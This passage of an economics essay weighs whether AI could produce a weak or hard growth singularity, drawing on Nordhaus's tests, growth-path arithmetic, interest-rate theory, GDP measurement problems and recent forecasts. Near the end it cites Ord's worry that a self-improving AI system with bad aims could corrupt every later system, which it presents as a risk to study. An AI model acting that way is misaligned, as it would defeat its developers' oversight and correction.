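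Outsiders would also need data on how fast the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance is falling, and on how laboratories divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on AI systems that do research. A laboratory could test whether labour can replace experiments by giving teams random amounts of each. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

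The clearest test would be to see what happened to progress if a laboratory's staff and chips stopped growing. Progress would keep speeding up if AI's effect on its own improvement were above the threshold, and would slow down if it were below, even with AI doing most of the work. No leading laboratory wants to run this experiment, but a long chip shortage might create similar conditions.

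## Can early data tell the paths apart?

Different kinds of growth can produce nearly the same data for decades. Forecasters still have to infer the kind of growth from those data, because nobody can hold a whole economy's machines and workers constant to see whether growth keeps speeding up.

### Why the paths look alike

Among the example paths given at the start, the Type I path has a growth rate that begins at 2% and doubles every 20 years. It stays ahead of the hyperbola until a little after year 43, but never by more than about 17%. By year 45 the hyperbola has reached 10 and the Type I path about 8.7, and in year 50 the hyperbola becomes infinite.

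The match gets much closer if we choose the parameters to fit. If the growth rate doubles every 25 years instead of every 20, the Type I path stays within 3% of the hyperbola for the first 35 years. An error of 0.1 percentage points a year in measured inflation would hide a difference of that size. But in year 50, when the hyperbola is infinite, this path has reached 8.7 times its starting level.

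If booms and recessions typically push a year's growth about two percentage points above or below its trend, a step from 2% to 4% would be statistically clear after about four years. But growth rates on the original Type I path and the hyperbola differ by less than 0.8 points throughout the first 35 years, so even a ten-year average couldn't reliably distinguish them.

A curve's good fit to a short series is weak evidence about the kind of growth. It is more informative to compare the growth rate with the size of the quantity, and to count doublings instead of years.

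| Size of the quantity | Growth rate on the hyperbola | Growth rate on the Type I path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 8% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 16% | 9.2% |
| 16 | 32% | 11.6% |

After one doubling of output the growth rates are still close. After four, the hyperbola is growing almost three times as fast, but it is also only three years from infinity. AI capabilities double much faster than output, so their pattern could become clear sooner if researchers could agree on how to measure them. Even a long data series can mislead, as the population hyperbola of 1960 did when it fitted two thousand years of data and then failed within a few decades.

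### Nordhaus's six tests

Before growth speeds up, signs of the change might appear elsewhere in the economy. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests for such signs. He concluded that a singularity was not near, but that the tests could give early warning of one.

The tests come from a model with two inputs, labour and information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, firms rely more and more on the input that improves fastest, and information capital eventually earns nearly all income. The economy then consists of machines that produce better machines. In a simulation with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years. Wages take off too, because total income grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

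The result is a Type I explosion, as in the fully automated economy of Aghion and colleagues. Nordhaus dates a singularity from when growth passes 20% a year. Hyperbolic growth or a large enough step up in the growth rate would also cross that threshold, so positive results would be evidence against unchanged growth but wouldn't show which kind of singularity was coming.

The table gives the results for the United States in an earlier version of the paper, Nordhaus (2017).

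| Sign of a singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | About 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
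| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Up, mainly because of intellectual property | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains in information technology are raising productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

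Such dates depend heavily on the period used for extrapolation. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) reports that labour's share of US income had fallen to a record low of 52.8% by September, from 54.1% in the figures available in May. That leaves 47.2% for capital, as Nordhaus defines it. Capital's share would reach 80% around 2096 at his pace of 0.47 points a year, but around 2035 at the pace of those few months.

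Labour's share was also falling long before modern AI. The economist Brent Neiman and his colleagues found that it generally fell most where computing and communications equipment had become cheaper fastest, which fits Nordhaus's model. In *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, Neiman also considers explanations unrelated to automation, such as more expensive housing, tax incentives and changes in how statisticians count software, but rejects them as the main cause. He thinks technology is a leading explanation for the sharp fall of the past five quarters.

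Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that are getting cheaper, which would speed up growth. In data on 89 categories of US consumption going back to 1929, the categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This supports the weak-link argument about the direction of the effect, but the effect has so far slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

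### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns Nordhaus's approach into the Transformation Tracker, a regularly updated set of 12 US indicators. The tracker keeps three of his six signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital.

The lab left out the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. It may rise at first, if machines accumulate before they raise output much. Once growth depends on machines alone, each machine would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity, so that result now looks ambiguous.

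To classify an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend with random fluctuations to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates many possible paths for the years since, assuming the trend went flat in 2010, and compares the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A value in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of transformation, one in the next 15% as mild evidence, one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence, and anything in between as neutral.

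The table gives the reading of 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence | What a high value would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Any kind of speed-up, including a level gain |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | The same, from better technology or organisation |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | The same, or machines replacing workers |
| 10-year real interest rate | Mild | Expected growth, or heavy borrowing |
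| Capital's share of income | Strong | Machines replacing workers |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Electronics made almost without workers |
| The same share in the highest-scoring industry | Neutral | One industry that hardly needs workers |
| Information equipment's share of business equipment | Mild | A computing boom |
| Software's share of software and research capital | Mild | A software boom |
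| Software and research's share of business capital | Strong | Knowledge becoming a larger part of capital |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | More physical activity |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | The same, or more data centres |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rates six indicators as neutral, four as mild and two as strong. In May, seven were neutral and three were mild. Real interest rates, which were neutral when the lab launched the tracker, have since moved to mild. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

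Six of the 12 indicators are mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the indicators overlap and the method counts a trend as evidence even if it has simply continued since 2010. Both strong readings are trends of this kind. The lab deliberately chose to count persistent trends, which is reasonable because a slow transformation could look like one, but "strong" evidence therefore needn't involve any acceleration.

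None of the indicators can distinguish a weak singularity from a hard one in advance. Growth rates could eventually distinguish them, after several doublings of output. The shares, such as capital's share of income, can't, because no share can exceed 100%. Capital would earn nearly all income both in an economy that grew at a steady 10% without workers and in one heading towards infinite growth.

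The supply-chain shares are most useful for judging whether faster growth would last. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with owners of capital, whether at the final producer or at any of its suppliers. If the share reached 100%, machines could make both the product and the machines that produce it without any workers. That industry would then no longer have the weak links that turn an acceleration into a level gain. So far the highest share is flat and below an earlier peak, and the share for electronics is flat or slightly falling.

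Several other indicators respond to spending on AI even if AI does little for output. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that capital spending by five technology companies equalled 2.3% of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025. This spending will tend to raise information capital's share and electricity generation. A real acceleration in computing could also fail to show up in energy use, because computers become more efficient. Nordhaus roughly estimates that the power needed for a given amount of computation has fallen by a factor of ten trillion since the early electronic computer ENIAC.

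Productivity is a more relevant measure, but its early movements are ambiguous. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average for the past decade (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). He calls this the start of a "harvest phase". In his theory, firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which lowers measured productivity, and benefit later. His lab nevertheless classes labour productivity growth as neutral. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

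If Brynjolfsson's theory is right, flat productivity fits both an unchanged economy and the early phase of a transformation. In *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) interpret the near-normal growth of total factor productivity since late 2022 as the early phase of a transformation. The theory also implies that fitted curves could mislead, because growth might rise from 1% to 2% to 3% as firms finish reorganising, which looks super-exponential, and then settle back at 2%.

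### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets might show what investors expect before it happens. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders have to offer them higher interest. People who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason to save too. In a simple textbook form,

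real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + annual risk of extinction

where θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When they first made the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

Even if the theory is right, interest rates are a poor guide to the kind of growth. The table gives the real yields lenders would charge if they knew the future exactly, assuming impatience of 1%, θ = 1 and no risk of extinction.

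| Path | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged growth at 2% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Level gain of 30%, spread over 13 years | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Immediate step to 4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Type I path | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Hyperbola | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The 10-year yield, which the Stanford lab tracks, is the same for a level gain and a permanent step, and barely rises for the hyperbola. Even the 30-year yield is lower on the way to a hard singularity than on the Type I path. A yield reflects average growth over the life of the loan, and most of the hyperbola's growth comes in its last few years.

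Evidence from the bond market also fits the theory poorly. Andrews and Farboodi studied 17 releases of frontier AI models and found that US Treasury yields fell around them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats this as a puzzle, since both faster growth and a risk of extinction should raise yields. The usual interpretation is that the releases led investors to expect less growth. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author doubt that this fully explains the fall.

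In a newer model, yields can fall even if investors expect an explosion. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This might happen because people who live on wages and expect machines to take over their jobs have a strong reason to save, and to keep their savings in safe assets.

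Yet Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that interest rates could rise substantially before AI transforms the economy. In that model, a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. Whether the expectation of AI raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on who expects to own the machines, which the simple formula leaves out.

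Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that "economic growth" can mean different things. Savers care about how useful an extra dollar will be in the future. If AI mostly makes existing goods abundant, an extra dollar will matter little, but if it creates highly desirable new goods that are still expensive, people have good reason to save for them.

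Borrowing for data centres could also push up interest rates even if expected growth stayed the same. The mild reading in July is therefore slight evidence that something has changed and almost no evidence about future growth.

### When GDP misses the acceleration

So far the difficulty has been inferring a growth path from measured output. But technology could accelerate enormously without lastingly changing how fast measured output grows. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that real GDP is a much worse guide to possible futures than most economists and AI forecasters assume.

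Real GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and food output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before, and now they have music too. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%.

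This resembles Baumol's cost disease, but in the usual weak-link models slow-growing goods hold back living standards, whereas here the new good makes everyone better off while lowering measured growth. The problem arises because people's tastes change as they get richer. If everyone divided their budget in the same way at given prices, whatever their income, real GDP could in principle track living standards correctly.

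In Trammell's most extreme example, every good has its own hard singularity. He numbers the goods by the date at which they become free. Productivity in making good n at time t is 1/(n − t), which follows a hyperbola to infinity at time n. People can get only a limited amount of satisfaction from any one good, so they spend almost nothing on goods that are nearly free. All their spending goes to goods that will become free within the next unit of time. For a good with i units to go,

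spending weight × growth rate = (−4i log i) × (−1/(i log i)) = 4

As a good approaches its singularity, its growth rate rises without limit while its share of spending falls towards zero. These effects cancel exactly, so GDP grows at a constant 400% per unit of time. If one unit is 200 years, that is 2% a year, about the rate in rich countries over the past century.

Old books are a real example. Anyone with an internet connection can open unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so the supply is effectively infinite. GDP didn't explode, because people spend their money on new books instead. Trammell tentatively suggests that this kind of process helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady.

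Trammell accepts that GDP has been a good guide to prosperity so far, since people generally live better in countries with higher GDP and in later centuries. But he points out that these comparisons hold the course of technology fixed, so we can't use them to judge whether a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one in which people invented more new goods.

Trammell's argument proves that technology and GDP can diverge, but how far they will depends on how quickly new goods arrive and how soon people have enough of the old ones. He still thinks that if machines automated everything, growth millions of times faster than today's would be a natural central case, though it could also be slower than today's. After allowing for bottlenecks that no machine can remove, such as natural beaches and human company, he gives a median forecast of GDP growth peaking at about ten times its current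 rate.

This is a serious problem because a weak singularity is defined by the pace of technological progress, and neutral readings for output and productivity growth can't rule one out. Total factor productivity has the same problem, because economists calculate it from real GDP. Output can also accelerate when technological progress doesn't, as in Nordhaus's model, where technology improves at a constant rate. Whether a singularity counts as weak or hard also depends on the measure. In Trammell's example, the supply of every good reaches infinity at a finite date while GDP grows at a constant rate.

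Trammell doesn't think any single measure could replace GDP. He suggests energy use to track how fast civilisation uses up its physical resources. For living standards, *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes a measure based on how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If life gets better while extra spending adds less and less to it, people will give up more money to stay alive. The paper's examples include the banker Nathan Rothschild, whose enormous wealth couldn't save him from a fatal infection in 1836.

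Forecasters can also use the gap between technology and GDP to excuse a failed forecast, as Kurzweil did when he defended his growth prediction. Naming the measure in advance prevents this. For technology, that could be the cost of a fixed task or the time needed to develop a vaccine. A forecast that AI will halve vaccine development time every five years would be wrong if the time fell more slowly, whatever happened to GDP.

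## What the distinction changes in forecasts and plans

Most forecasters avoid the question of infinite growth by setting a threshold growth rate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls growth in world output "explosive" if it exceeds 30% a year, a rate at which the world economy would double in less than three years. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

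The 30% threshold for explosive growth doesn't separate the two kinds of singularity. Of the example paths that start at 2% growth, the hyperbola crosses it a little over three years before output becomes infinite, the Type I path crosses it in year 78, and the path that steps up to 4% never crosses it. A one-time gain in the level of output can also cross it. If AI raised output 16-fold over nine years, growth would stay above 30% throughout and then fall back to 2%. A forecaster can therefore predict explosive growth without predicting any singularity, or rule out explosive growth and still expect a weak singularity.

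Davidson counts even a rise in growth to 4% a year as part of the "standard story", his name for forecasts that broadly continue the past century. An economy growing at 4% from 2025 would be more than four times as large by 2100 as one growing at 2%.

He also cites a survey in which every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it seems, because an average below 5% can include a burst of much faster growth. Eight years at 30% and 72 years at 2%, for example, average only 4.8%. The survey also gave the experts no chance to comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely.

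One objection on Davidson's list is that the models behind explosive growth imply infinite output. A threshold of 30% a year makes this objection easier to answer, because an economy can grow faster than that and then level off while its output is still finite. The sunlight limit described earlier would allow about 28 years of growth at 30%.

### How long the faster growth lasts

The growth rate in a single year doesn't show whether the growth will last. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups for forecasts as far ahead as 2050. In their rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people. For this scenario, the economists forecast GDP growth of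 3.5% by 2050.

That is remarkably low, given that the machines would have existed for 20 years by then, long enough for many of the growth models above to produce an explosion. The economists seem to expect a small step up in growth at most. Their forecast is 1.8 percentage points above the typical long-run baseline of 1.7%, and if growth ran that much faster from 2030 to 2050, the economy would end up 43% larger than at the baseline rate. A one-time gain in output of that size, spread over the same 20 years, would produce the same growth figures.

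Part of the explanation is that the scenario describes what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use. The range of forecasts was also much wider under rapid progress, and two co-authors, Halperin and Trammell, have given much higher forecasts of their own. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Someone can therefore expect superhuman AI by 2030 without expecting explosive economic growth.

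*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher numbers over a much shorter period. It presents three scenarios, written for Anthropic, without assigning probabilities. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. The scenarios stop in 2030, largely because the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

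The 15% comes almost entirely from machines taking over tasks. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues state that their model cannot generate a singularity, because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation, and that it probably underestimates AI's effect on innovation. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer made the same criticism.

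A rough calculation suggests that growth of this kind would run out within a few years. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of workers in the model, and labour earns 60% of income, so cognitive work probably earns about 40% of all income. With σ = 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, the weak-link formula implies that infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply output by 1.7 if the workers it replaced stayed idle, and by 2.8 if they all moved to other tasks. In the extreme scenario, output has already been multiplied by 1.3 in 2030. At 15% growth a year, it would reach these limits two to six years later. Robots, heavy investment or faster research could prolong the growth, but automating cognitive work alone gives a one-time rise in the level of output.

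Official forecasts are much lower and often come with a time limit. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr consider it reasonable to expect an extra 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth for a decade. In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to global growth and gave an illustration covering a decade (The Straits Times, *AI has potential to lift global growth by half a percentage point*).

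The table gives output as a multiple of what it would be without AI, and shows how much that multiple depends on whether the extra growth lasts.

| Forecast or scenario | If the extra growth stops at the end of the forecast | By 2050, if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Wynne and Derr: 0.3 extra points for a decade | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Georgieva: 0.5 extra points for a decade | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Anthropic, substantial: growth doubles by 2030 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
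| Anthropic, extreme: 15% growth by 2030 | 1.3 | 14.5 |

In the official forecasts, whether the acceleration is permanent changes the size of the economy by only a few per cent. In the extreme scenario, a temporary acceleration leaves the economy a third larger than it would otherwise have been, while a permanent one makes it 14 times as large.

Governments that borrow against future growth have a particular interest in the answer. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that if AI permanently raised US growth by two percentage points, the national debt would fall from about 120% of GDP to 65% over 30 years, compared with a future without AI. A 30% level gain would reduce it only to about 92%. Yet while that gain was still arriving, a finance ministry could easily mistake it for the permanent step. (Both figures assume that interest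 rates don't rise along with growth.)

### Checking a forecast of 7%

Wachter and Wachter also offer one of the few explicit long-run forecasts, growth of about 7% a year. They start from the $2.45 trillion that five technology companies have spent or are likely to spend on equipment and buildings between 2024 and 2027. If the companies aren't wasting their money, AI must have become productive enough to justify the investment. The required increase in productivity is

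(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 = 2.7-fold

where 2,452 is the spending and 620 the earlier stock of AI capital, both in billions of dollars, and the other numbers allow for a quarter of the capital wearing out each year. Wachter and Wachter then assume that further booms of the same size may follow. They give a boom a 50% chance in 2029, a 50% chance in 2030 and a 4% chance in each later year. A 4% chance of a 169% gain gives expected growth of 6.8% a year.

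The 4% comes from share prices, not investment data, despite the paper's title. Wachter and Wachter take the return that investors require, about 8%, and subtract the 1% that shares pay in dividends. The remaining 7% is the growth in dividends that would justify the price. This assumes a reward for risk of five percentage points, and assuming four would lower the result by a point. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, and counting those payments would lower it further.

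The 7% is also the growth rate of the AI sector. The whole economy would approach that rate only once AI made up nearly all of output. If no boom arrives in 2029 or 2030, AI makes up about 8% of output, so 6.8% growth in that sector adds only about half a percentage point to overall growth. AI is then expected to raise GDP by about 30% by 2050. Growth would also come in jumps, with a 44% chance of no boom between 2030 and 2050.

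Wachter and Wachter call the case with booms in both 2029 and 2030 the "singularity". They put its cumulative GDP gain by 2030 at 58% in the abstract but about 40% in the introduction. The higher figure fits the model once companies have had time to install the extra equipment. AI starts at 3.1% of output, and three booms (including the one already under way) multiply it 19.5-fold, to about 60% of the original economy. Adding the other 97% brings the total to about 157% of the original economy, a gain of about 57%. For 2050, they give a gain of 200% in the introduction and 231% in the main text, with a range from 58% to 440%.

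### Singularities that stay finite

Nothing in Wachter and Wachter's "singularity" becomes infinite. The AI sector has the same expected growth rate after 2030 in all their scenarios, so the singularity differs from the milder cases only by a gain in level. If booms kept arriving at the assumed rate, every scenario would be a weak singularity.

In a chart in the Dallas article, "singularity" means something much more extreme. The chart extends US output per person to 2050 along several lines. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes one that rises vertically towards a world without scarcity and another that falls to zero, labelled "extinction". Wynne and Derr see little evidence for either singularity, and their preferred line adds a few thousand dollars per person by 2050.

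The chart has no line for a lasting but finite acceleration. If annual growth in output per person rose from its historical 1.9% to 4%, Americans in 2050 would be about 70% richer than on the old trend. A reader who sensibly rejects the vertical line might expect a gain of about 3% without considering anything in between.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that "the singularity is here", by which he meant something close to a weak singularity. Clark explains in the text of the lecture (*Import AI 477*, 2026) that he means AI greatly increasing the pace of science and technology, until people find it hard to keep up. He expects science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. His claim does not require any quantity to become infinite, but it leaves open how long the faster progress would last.

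Clark's economic example was a scenario he called "singularity-esque," in which US GDP reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). Financial Express traces the number to Anthropic's extreme scenario, which comes from the model that cannot produce a singularity.

Clark had earlier predicted growth of 3–5% and rejected forecasts of 20–30%, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. His prediction is close to Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5%. Growth of 3–5% would also be a weak singularity if it lasted, and it is a much easier forecast to defend than growth of 15%.

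### How much warning institutions get

The kind of growth hardly affects the dates of milestones that are only a few doublings away. Among the example paths, output reaches ten times its starting level in year 45 on the hyperbola, year 46 on the Type I path and year 58 after a step to 4%, so somebody planning for a tenfold economy can largely ignore the dispute about infinite growth. For a thousandfold gain, the dates are years 50, 74 and 173 respectively.

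The dispute matters more for how long institutions have between the first clear sign of acceleration and the point where they can no longer keep up. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles in a year, roughly as METR found at Anthropic. If this was a one-time step, the pace stays at the new level. The table shows what happens if the acceleration continues on the Type I path, assuming the pace keeps doubling every year.

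| Pace compared with the start | Type I path | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | year 1 | year 1 |
| 10 times | year 3.3 | year 1.8 |
| 100 times | year 6.6 | year 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | year 10 | year 1.998 |

If a legislature began work when the pace of progress had doubled, it would have more than two years on the Type I path before progress reached ten times its original pace, but less than ten months on the hyperbola. The next tenfold increase would take another three years and four months on the Type I path and 66 days on the hyperbola, and no parliament or regulator works that quickly. A minimum length for each round of development would slow the later stages of the hyperbola, but it might have no effect in the first ten months.

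Even a finite acceleration could be too fast for existing institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If technology normally improves by 2% a year, a century's progress is a 7.4-fold improvement, and achieving it in ten years requires growth of 20% a year. That rate is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, and it could end after the decade, leaving technology at a higher level but growing no faster than before.

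To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

When technological progress speeds up, people don't think, talk or learn any faster, and elections and court cases stay on their old timetables. History would take the same course in less time only if these sped up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

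Their forecast depends on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, with computing power increasing 2.5-fold and efficiency tenfold. Even with strongly diminishing returns, this would be more than enough to sustain 20% growth for a decade. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, that requires research effort to jump tenfold and then grow by 60% a year, a 4,000-fold increase in total. At 25-fold a year, AI would supply that within three years of matching human researchers.

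Slow experiments are a more serious obstacle than diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that particle physics and drug development would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. The century of progress would therefore be uneven, which might make it harder to manage. For example, new software weapons could arrive years before the vaccines or factories that would help people cope with other dangers.

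### How far ahead the leader gets

When progress speeds up, a fixed delay between two competitors becomes a larger gap in capability. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improving AI could widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

The size of this effect depends on the growth path. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path three months apart, and software efficiency triples each year before the acceleration. During that period, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. If the pace doubles and stays there, the ratio settles at 1.7. If the pace follows the table above, the ratio after 1.8 years is 2.4 on the Type I path and 5.9 on the hyperbola. A week before the hyperbola becomes infinite, the ratio is about 300.

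The lead also becomes overwhelming on the Type I path, but later. It is 7.5-fold after three years and 57-fold after four. A front-runner could therefore gain such a lead without a hard singularity, as long as growth kept accelerating. If growth instead steps up to a faster constant rate, the lead grows once and then stays the same.

A minimum generation time would limit the lead. If every round of development takes at least three months, a rival three months behind is never more than one round behind. The gap is then the improvement from a single round, which might be twofold or much more. Rivals can also narrow it by hiring the leader's staff or copying published methods, and the leader needs time to turn better software into money or military power. These factors would matter much less if a 300-fold lead opened up within weeks.

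### Steady progress and explosions

People arguably spend too much time debating explosions. AI is already improving fast enough to become superhuman in most fields within several years. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take 6.3 years with steady growth and 3.4 years with λ + φ at 1.2. Most of the necessary preparations are the same in both cases, and many take more than 6.3 years.

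Slowing AI down might also seem pointless if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace of progress from 2026 would postpone one from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2038. On this view, only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and competition between companies and countries makes a halt very unlikely.

The first part of this case is right about preparations that people can finish before the acceleration, but it is much weaker for work that has to happen during the acceleration. Ord worries that faster self-improvement would speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, so that safety research, careful decision-making within companies and society's understanding of AI would all fall behind. He adds that a single AI system with bad aims could corrupt every system built after it.

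Faster progress also makes the jump between releases larger, which gives society fewer chances to learn from moderately powerful systems. If efficiency triples each year and a new model comes out every six months, each model is about 1.7 times as efficient as the last. If progress is ten times as fast and the release schedule stays the same, each model is 243 times as efficient as the last, a jump that would otherwise have been spread over ten releases. A flaw that would have caused a small accident in the third of those ten models might first appear in a system as powerful as the tenth.

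The argument about slowing down is incomplete because a slower overall pace and a minimum time per round have different effects. Halving the pace only doubles every interval in an explosion, so 66 days become 132. A minimum time per round changes the kind of growth. In Solomonoff's example, a rule imposing the three-month minimum would delay the trillionfold gain by almost nine years, but it would cause almost no delay if growth never became explosive.

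Ord's list of possible restrictions on self-improvement includes limits on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. The hard part is getting everyone to comply. A laboratory that ignored the rule while its rivals obeyed it could gain the lead that the rule was meant to prevent, and the incentive to cheat would be greatest when growth was fastest.

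MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some problems can wait until better AI is available to help solve them. How many can wait depends on the growth path, because a slower acceleration leaves more time between the first trustworthy AI advisers and the most dangerous technologies. Agreements to share power can't wait, whatever the growth path, because a laboratory or government has much more reason to sign one while it might still lose the race than once it is far ahead.
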